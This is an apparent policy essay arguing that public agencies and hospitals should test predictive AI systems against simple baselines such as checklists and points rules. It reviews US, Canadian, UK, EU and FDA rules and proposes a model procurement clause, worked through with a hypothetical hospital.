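| 200 places, current model | 884 |
| 200 places, better model (explains 9%) | 1,126 |
| 300 places, current model | 1,280 |

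The current model is clearly worth having, because it more than doubles the gain from random selection. Adding 100 places to the program would then gain another 396 points, while switching to the better model would gain 242. If each place costs $1,000, the better model is a better purchase than more places only if it costs less than about $61,000. Perdomo points out that better prediction usually requires more information about people, which reduces their privacy and costs the district money.

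Perdomo's prediction-access ratio is the gain from adding places divided by the gain from better prediction. For equal small increases in access (α) and prediction quality (γ), the ratio is roughly γ/α when places are scarce and the average benefit is small, so the case for adding places is stronger when a service can help fewer people.

This applies only when the intervention benefits the people who receive it. Extra fraud investigations or jail places don't, and much of the value of better prediction there comes from investigating or jailing fewer people.

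Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, asked a similar question about German jobseekers, using records of about 554,000 periods of unemployment. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and interviewing 25% would reach 56%. Reaching three-quarters of the long-term unemployed would require interviewing about 40% of all jobseekers.

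In one theoretical model, better prediction matters most when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. Most real systems are in between, where adding a percentage point of capacity usually helps more than explaining another percentage point of the variation. The two improvements may cost very different amounts, so an office still needs to know their prices to choose between them.

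A decision tree with four levels of questions fits on a single page, and it found 1% to 8% fewer of the people most at risk than the complex model did. The office could make up the difference by doing more interviews, so it can compare the cost of those interviews with the cost of the complex model.

Better prediction can't remove a shortage. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) used shelter data from a large North American city to calculate the effect of housing families before single adults. With homes for only 5% of people in shelters, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get one. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees' chances would be 26% higher than others'. Splitting the homes 70:30 between families and single adults would reduce that relative difference to 13%.

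The gap may be fair, since families may need housing more. The priority rule causes it, so enough extra homes would remove it but a more accurate model wouldn't. Moon and Guha warn governments against treating prioritisation as a way to do more with less, though they don't reject it.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS. They identify seven recurring flaws:

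- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome may differ from what matters, as rearrest differs from crime.
- New cases may differ from the training data.
- Much of what happens to people is unpredictable.
- Error rates may differ between groups in ways that no technical fix can remove.
- People may be unable to contest a decision.
- People may change their answers or behaviour to get a better score.

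The first flaw is the most important for a service deciding what to buy. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminders reduce missed court dates. A court that focuses only on predicting which defendants will miss a date could buy a very accurate model without ever trying text message reminders.

In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", so developers would have to justify each one before using it. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead argue that the systems fail on their own terms.

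 Either way, they want more justification for a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, than for one that offers an opportunity.

Supporters of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argued in 2015 that deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires a prediction of rain, not a theory of what causes it. Their main policy example was hip and knee replacement, which does little good for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They estimated that taking the operations planned for the 10% of patients at highest risk of dying and giving them to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations.

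Wang and colleagues argue that reallocating surgeries away from the patients forecast as most likely to die would delay surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The forecast also doesn't show who would benefit most from surgery. They object less to reallocating surgeries from only the riskiest 1% of patients.

Another reply is that the alternatives have flaws too. Wang and colleagues themselves discuss Johnson and Zhang, who argue that officials often write eligibility rules with vague goals, never test them, and add categories to please interest groups. Judges and points rules can also wrongly equate rearrest with crime or do badly on new kinds of cases. The Wisconsin system ranked students well, which weakens the claim about unpredictability. By Perdomo's formula, even weak predictions can improve on random selection.

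Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* that predictions used to allocate social goods must provide reasons that people can broadly accept, and that whether they do depends partly on the prediction method. For example, an estimate of how much sooner a jobseeker would find work with training is a better reason for offering them a place than a risk score alone.

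These replies rebut a blanket rejection of prediction, but developers should still have to justify each system. A baseline comparison provides part of that justification because it can show that a system predicts better than a points rule, but it can't show that acting on the predictions does any good.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deploy the AI | Staff with the AI get better results than staff with the best simple rule, by enough to cover all the extra costs, and people can contest harmful decisions |
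| Use the simple rule | The rule does at least as well as the existing process, and the AI's lead over it is too small or uncertain to justify the cost |
| Expand capacity | The help works, people who need it are going without, and more places do more good for the money than better predictions |
| Stop | The system does more harm than good compared with the existing process, or the action it triggers doesn't work |

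The hospital could automate its checklist and spend the $300,000 on three more nurses, if each costs $100,000. That might help more than the AI would on a ward where staff already respond too slowly to alarms. To find out, the hospital could add nurses on some wards and the AI on others, and compare how quickly deteriorating patients get treatment. If the evidence is still too uncertain to choose, the hospital can keep its checklist and extend the trial.

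Before an agency stops using a system, it should also compare the system with whatever would replace it, because someone or something still has to decide the cases. In Amsterdam, caseworkers decided them after the city shelved Smart Check. In Dane County, the main problem may be cash bail rather than the score. If bail rarely changes what defendants do, the county should consider whether to keep using it before looking for a better way to choose who has to pay it.

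## Putting a baseline requirement into deployment standards

A hospital or agency can voluntarily compare an AI system with a baseline, but public records contain few signs that agencies do. Several governments have rules that come close to requiring this comparison.

| Who the rule covers | What the AI is compared with | Who checks | If the AI does no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2024 | "Alternative strategies", but only if the agency can't measure the benefit | An office in the same agency | The agency should not use the AI if its benefits don't outweigh its risks |
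| US agencies, since 2025 | The existing process | A reviewer in the same agency | Nothing automatic |
| Organisations that follow the US voluntary framework | "Viable non-AI alternative systems" | Nobody | Nothing |
| Canadian federal departments | Current performance and non-automated processes | A central office and, for riskier systems, outside experts | Nothing automatic |
| UK public bodies | The previous process and alternatives | Nobody outside the department | Nothing |
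| High-risk AI in the EU, from 2027 | Nothing | Usually the developer | Nothing automatic |
| Most medical devices reviewed in the US | A similar device already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA can still clear it if it is as safe and effective |

### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) required agencies to assess any AI that affected people's rights or safety. They had to state its expected benefit and, if possible, quantify it, for example as a reduction in wait times. If they couldn't measure the benefit, they were supposed to show that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies".

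This required a comparison only where it was hardest to make. An agency that wanted friendlier letters had to argue that AI was the best way to write them, while an agency that could count its correct fraud referrals only had to report a number, even though it could easily have tested a points-based rule on the same claims.

M-24-10 was stricter in other ways. Agencies were not supposed to use AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if realistic tests did not show the expected benefits. But a system could meet both requirements even if a checklist would have done just as well.

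The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it. For every high-impact use, an agency must now describe the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This is an improvement, but the agency can meet the requirement with "qualitative analysis" and doesn't have to compare the AI with a simple rule. For example, it could write that staff take three weeks to review a claim and that AI should be faster.

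A reviewer who did not help develop the system reads the assessment and notes any concerns. Another official then signs to accept the risk. An agency that skips the assessment must stop using the AI, but one that completes it and finds no advantage over its staff can apparently keep using the AI. The new minimum practices no longer include the instruction to reject AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks. Agencies must still have a plan to suspend AI that performs below an "appropriate level", which the memorandum doesn't define. A sensible definition would be the performance of the best baseline.

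Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. This is useful because a pilot is often the best way to make a comparison. But the exemption doesn't require a control group, so an agency could run a pilot for a year and learn that its staff like the tool without learning whether it works better than a non-AI baseline.

The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so someone who loses a benefit can't use it to challenge an agency that made no comparison. It doesn't cover systems that follow only rules written by people, so an agency could introduce an averaging rule like Robodebt's without any of these checks. A two-input regression fitted to data, however, would count as AI.

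### The voluntary US framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *Manage*, part of the accompanying playbook, recommends considering "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" to reduce the harm that AI might cause. NIST suggests that organisations document whether their risk teams have enough resources and how they will involve users and other affected people, but an organisation could document both without naming a non-AI alternative.

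NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. It could make the advice much more useful by adding a question about how the AI performed against the best alternative.

### Canada and Britain

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire about any system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results.

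The questions listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) come closer to a baseline requirement than the American rules do. They ask for the department's performance targets, how well it meets them now, and how the system should change its performance. They also ask whether the department considered a non-automated process and whether one would be available during a long outage.

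However, a department has to explain why it preferred automation only if it considered an alternative. Otherwise, it can just answer "no". Another question is what would happen without the system. Every option except "other" describes a problem, such as high costs or a late service, so a department whose existing process works well has no obvious answer.

The answers produce a risk score, which determines the safeguards the department needs. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, which puts it in the third of four levels. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from the score. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in the second level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department's most senior official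 must approve a third-level system but not a second-level one. Officials who don't know an answer are told to pick the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk.

Outside experts must review any system above the lowest level. Government of Canada (2025) guidance describes this review as a check of the assessment's content, technical soundness and ethics, and the review need not include testing an alternative. The directive's scope is a strength because it covers rules-based systems and simple statistical models as well as machine learning, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

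The result of a comparison also depends on which outcomes it measures. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared applicants' discussions on Reddit with the published assessment of a Canadian system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. They concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting and delay. People who post about their visas may not be typical applicants, but a comparison that measured only officers' time could still favour a system that made some applicants wait much longer.

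In Britain's transparency records, a department can fill in the fields for the previous process and alternatives without giving any performance figures.

### The EU and medical devices

The EU's AI Act has larger penalties but doesn't specify a baseline. Its high-risk category includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits and some that assess the risk of reoffending. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Developers who break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most developers in these fields assess their own compliance, although national authorities can investigate.

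An authority could decide that accuracy below that of a free checklist is not "appropriate", but the Act doesn't require it to. The technical standards that will support the Act are unfinished, so their drafters could still define "appropriate" relative to a baseline.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties, mainly because those standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2, 2030. Cooley appears to apply the 2030 date to every system intended for public authorities. Modulos, which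 sells compliance software, limits it to systems already in use, which fits the exemption better.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a product that performs no better than a basic rule could fall outside the Act. A European baseline requirement would also need to close this loophole.

Medical device review has the strictest enforcement, because a company can't sell a device that needs clearance until the FDA grants it. For most devices, the FDA asks whether the new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. An AI warning score could therefore win clearance by matching an older AI score, without anyone comparing either with a simple checklist such as NEWS. A hospital shouldn't treat clearance as evidence that a product beats its checklist. US law also exempts from review some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the reasons for its advice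 themselves.

### Using the laws that already exist

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that US agencies already have most of the legal powers they need to demand better evidence. A 1993 law on government performance requires agencies to compare their results with goals they set in advance. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a duty to use a baseline, such as human performance or an earlier version of the system.

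That reading is generous, because an agency can choose an easy goal. The Social Security Administration aimed to process new disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023, but it took 218 days and later set a goal of 215. The US border agency reported beating every target for the system it uses to pick out suspicious travellers and cargo. Those targets covered measures such as uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not false positives.

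Ho and colleagues propose matching the evaluation to the stakes. Agencies would report performance measures for every AI project, monitor the quality of purchased systems under their contracts, and run pilots or randomised trials for the most important uses. A 2018 law already requires agencies to plan evaluations of their "significant" programmes, and Ho and colleagues want high-impact AI to count as significant by default. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI.

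They also want Congress to invalidate contract terms that forbid testing. They describe a law school that, despite having its own experts in AI governance, nearly accepted a licence banning any "test or review" of an AI product. The school got the ban removed at the last minute. Federal agencies are better protected because current purchasing guidance requires contracts to allow independent evaluation.

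Legal powers are of little use without staff to use them. The Treasury Department has over 100,000 employees but fewer than five working full-time on evaluation. A small central office completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies from 2015 onward, but it no longer exists. Ho and colleagues suggest that foundations pay for an independent organisation to evaluate AI, much as the Ford Foundation helped create one for social programmes in the 1970s.

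These proposals would produce many more evaluations, but an agency could follow them all without ever testing a simple rule. A baseline requirement therefore has to name the simple rule that the agency must test.

### A model clause

A buyer could put the following clause in its purchasing policy and contracts, and a government could adopt it for high-impact AI.

1. The buyer names at least two baselines. One is its existing process as staff actually carry it out, and another is the best simple rule it can find or build for the same decision.
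2. Before anyone sees the results, the buyer gives a dated plan to a reviewer with no stake in the purchase. The plan fixes the versions, thresholds, cases, outcome, measure and smallest worthwhile gain. The reviewer can add a baseline.
3. The buyer tests the system and the baselines on the same recent cases from its own site. If staff will see the system's output, the buyer then runs a pilot that compares staff using the system with staff using the best simple rule.
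4. The buyer deploys the system only if the whole 95% interval for its lead over each baseline is above the smallest worthwhile gain. If the system's main benefit is lower cost, the plan may set a non-inferiority margin instead.
5. The buyer publishes the results within 90 days, whether or not the system passes, including results for important groups and any changes to the plan.
6. The supplier announces every update in advance, and the buyer repeats the test before using it. An urgent security repair can go live first, with a test within 30 days.
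7. The buyer keeps a fallback ready and trains staff to use it. If the system fails a test, the buyer switches to the fallback and can end the contract without penalty.
8. The supplier may not forbid testing or the publication of results.

Parts of this requirement have precedents. The EU will require thresholds chosen in advance, Canada asks about a fallback, and US agencies must consider the existing process. The main additions are the simple rule, the reviewer's power to add a baseline, and a consequence for failing.

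### A hospital applies the clause

A hospital with 40,000 patients a year is considering an AI warning score that would cost $300,000 a year. It decides that a net true positive is worth $10,000. To justify its cost, the AI must therefore add at least 30 net true positives a year, or 7.5 per 10,000 patients.

In an earlier test on 10,000 patients, the AI led the correctly added checklist by 22, but the interval, from 1 to 44, was too wide to show that the lead exceeds 7.5. The hospital therefore plans to use stored records from all 40,000 of last year's patients, none of whom the supplier used for training. If the true lead is 22, a test of this size has roughly a three-in-four chance of showing that it exceeds 7.5. A month-long silent run will follow to catch installation errors.

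The reviewer asks for one more baseline, a points rule that adds the worst readings of the past day to the current vital signs. The hospital builds it from older records. These are the invented results:

| Baseline | AI's lead per 10,000 patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist totals that nurses wrote down | 31 | 20 to 42 |
| Same checklist, added up by computer | 22 | 12 to 33 |
| New points rule | 11 | 2 to 20 |

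The AI clearly passes against both versions of the checklist. It may also be worth its price compared with the new points rule, since the estimate of 11 is above 7.5, but the interval extends down to 2, so the hospital can't deploy it yet under the clause.

If the supplier offers a discount, the hospital can consider it without changing its standard, because its plan fixed the value of a true case, not the price of the product. But a discount alone can't solve the problem, because even with a free licence, the other costs would be $150,000 a year and the AI would need a lead of more than 3.75.

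Meanwhile, the hospital can introduce the new points rule. Judging by the table, this would gain about 20 net true positives per 10,000 patients, or 80 a year, compared with the totals nurses write down now. The hospital can test the AI again when it has more data or a better version from the supplier.

Suppose a later version passes, does well in a pilot, and goes live on every ward. The supplier then releases an update that handles missing temperatures badly. The hospital tests the update on its stored cases and finds it does worse than the points rule, so the hospital keeps the old version. If the supplier has already withdrawn that version, the wards return to the points rule, which nurses have kept practising.

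The hospital should never give the supplier the outcomes of the stored cases. A supplier that knew which patients had deteriorated could tune its model to those cases, and the hospital would learn very little from the next test.

### Cost and delay

Testing can harm patients by delaying a good product. If the AI really adds 88 net true positives a year, a six-month delay loses 44 of them. Ho and colleagues reply that testing could speed up adoption of useful tools, because companies would have to compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much time evaluations add at first or save later.

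The harm from delaying an AI deployment depends on what the hospital can use in the meantime. The hypothetical hospital can get most of the AI's benefit from its new points rule. A hospital with no workable alternative has a stronger case for a quick pilot on some wards, which would help some patients immediately and leave the other wards as a control group.

A small hospital with 2,000 patients a year would need 20 years to collect 40,000 cases. It should instead be able to rely on published results from similar hospitals, combined with a short local test for installation errors and badly wrong risk estimates. Small hospitals' need for such results is one of the best reasons to make buyers publish them. A government could also fund one large test for many small hospitals.

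The requirement should cover only high-impact uses, because a full test makes no sense for a $2,000 tool that formats letters.

### Baselines chosen to lose

A buyer that has already decided to purchase a system can make the baseline easy to beat by picking a weak checklist, setting the checklist's threshold badly, or describing only the worst of its staff's work. The US performance targets show how easily agencies can pass tests they set for themselves.

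The reviewer's power to add a baseline is the main defence against a weak one. Building a baseline used to take a reviewer a lot of work, but Ellington and colleagues showed that AI can now do much of it. Rival suppliers could also propose baselines, since they have good reason to expose a weak one.

A baseline requirement works only if the reviewer is independent. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the factories they inspected. Likewise, a hospital's reviewer should not depend on the supplier or the manager who wants the product. The reviewer required by M-25-21 is a weak safeguard because they work for the agency buying the system.

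### Trade secrets

A buyer can compare a system with a checklist using only the system's scores, so the supplier can keep its code secret. When a US agency has no access to the model, M-25-21 requires it to use other methods, such as querying the system or sending test data to the supplier and getting the results back. Querying is better because the buyer can see that the scores come from the product it will use. If the data have to go to the supplier, the buyer should withhold the outcomes.

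An agency that detects fraud can publish how many incorrect claims each method found per 100 investigations while keeping its inputs and thresholds secret. Possible embarrassment to a supplier is no reason for a public body to hide a poor result from other buyers.

### Tasks with no obvious baseline

Even when nobody did the job before, the buyer can usually compare the system with random selection or an obvious rule, as in the example of the council that phones households at risk of homelessness.

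Occasionally this may not be possible, for example if a hospital might need to act in a new epidemic before it has any relevant records. The reviewer could then approve a temporary exception with an end date, and the hospital could collect outcomes from the first day to make the comparison later. US agencies can already get waivers if a requirement would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Their chief AI officers must confirm each waiver every year, but the memorandum sets no end date for them.

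### Protecting a bad status quo

If AI has to pass a demanding test and the existing process doesn't, a bad process can stay in use because it is already there. A welfare office might reject a model for being slightly biased and keep caseworkers who are more biased. Ho and colleagues similarly warn against holding AI to a standard of zero bias that people don't meet either.

A baseline requirement can help here because the buyer has to measure the existing process and publish its errors. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it tested them along with its model. The requirement would make such findings routine, but it wouldn't force the buyer to act on them. A stronger version would also require the buyer to replace its existing process if a simple rule clearly beat it and was lawful and fair.

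When the existing process is very bad, almost any AI system can beat it, including one that shouldn't be used. If staff wrongly accuse half the people they investigate, a system that wrongly accuses 40% is an improvement, but it is still too unreliable to justify fining anyone. Besides a baseline, buyers therefore need minimum standards, including a lawful basis for each decision and a real chance to appeal.

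The same tests should apply to AI that is already in use. The EU's exemption for older systems could leave a poor product in place for years as long as its design hardly changes. A government could set a date for each existing high-impact system's first comparison with a simple baseline, starting with systems that can take away someone's liberty or income.
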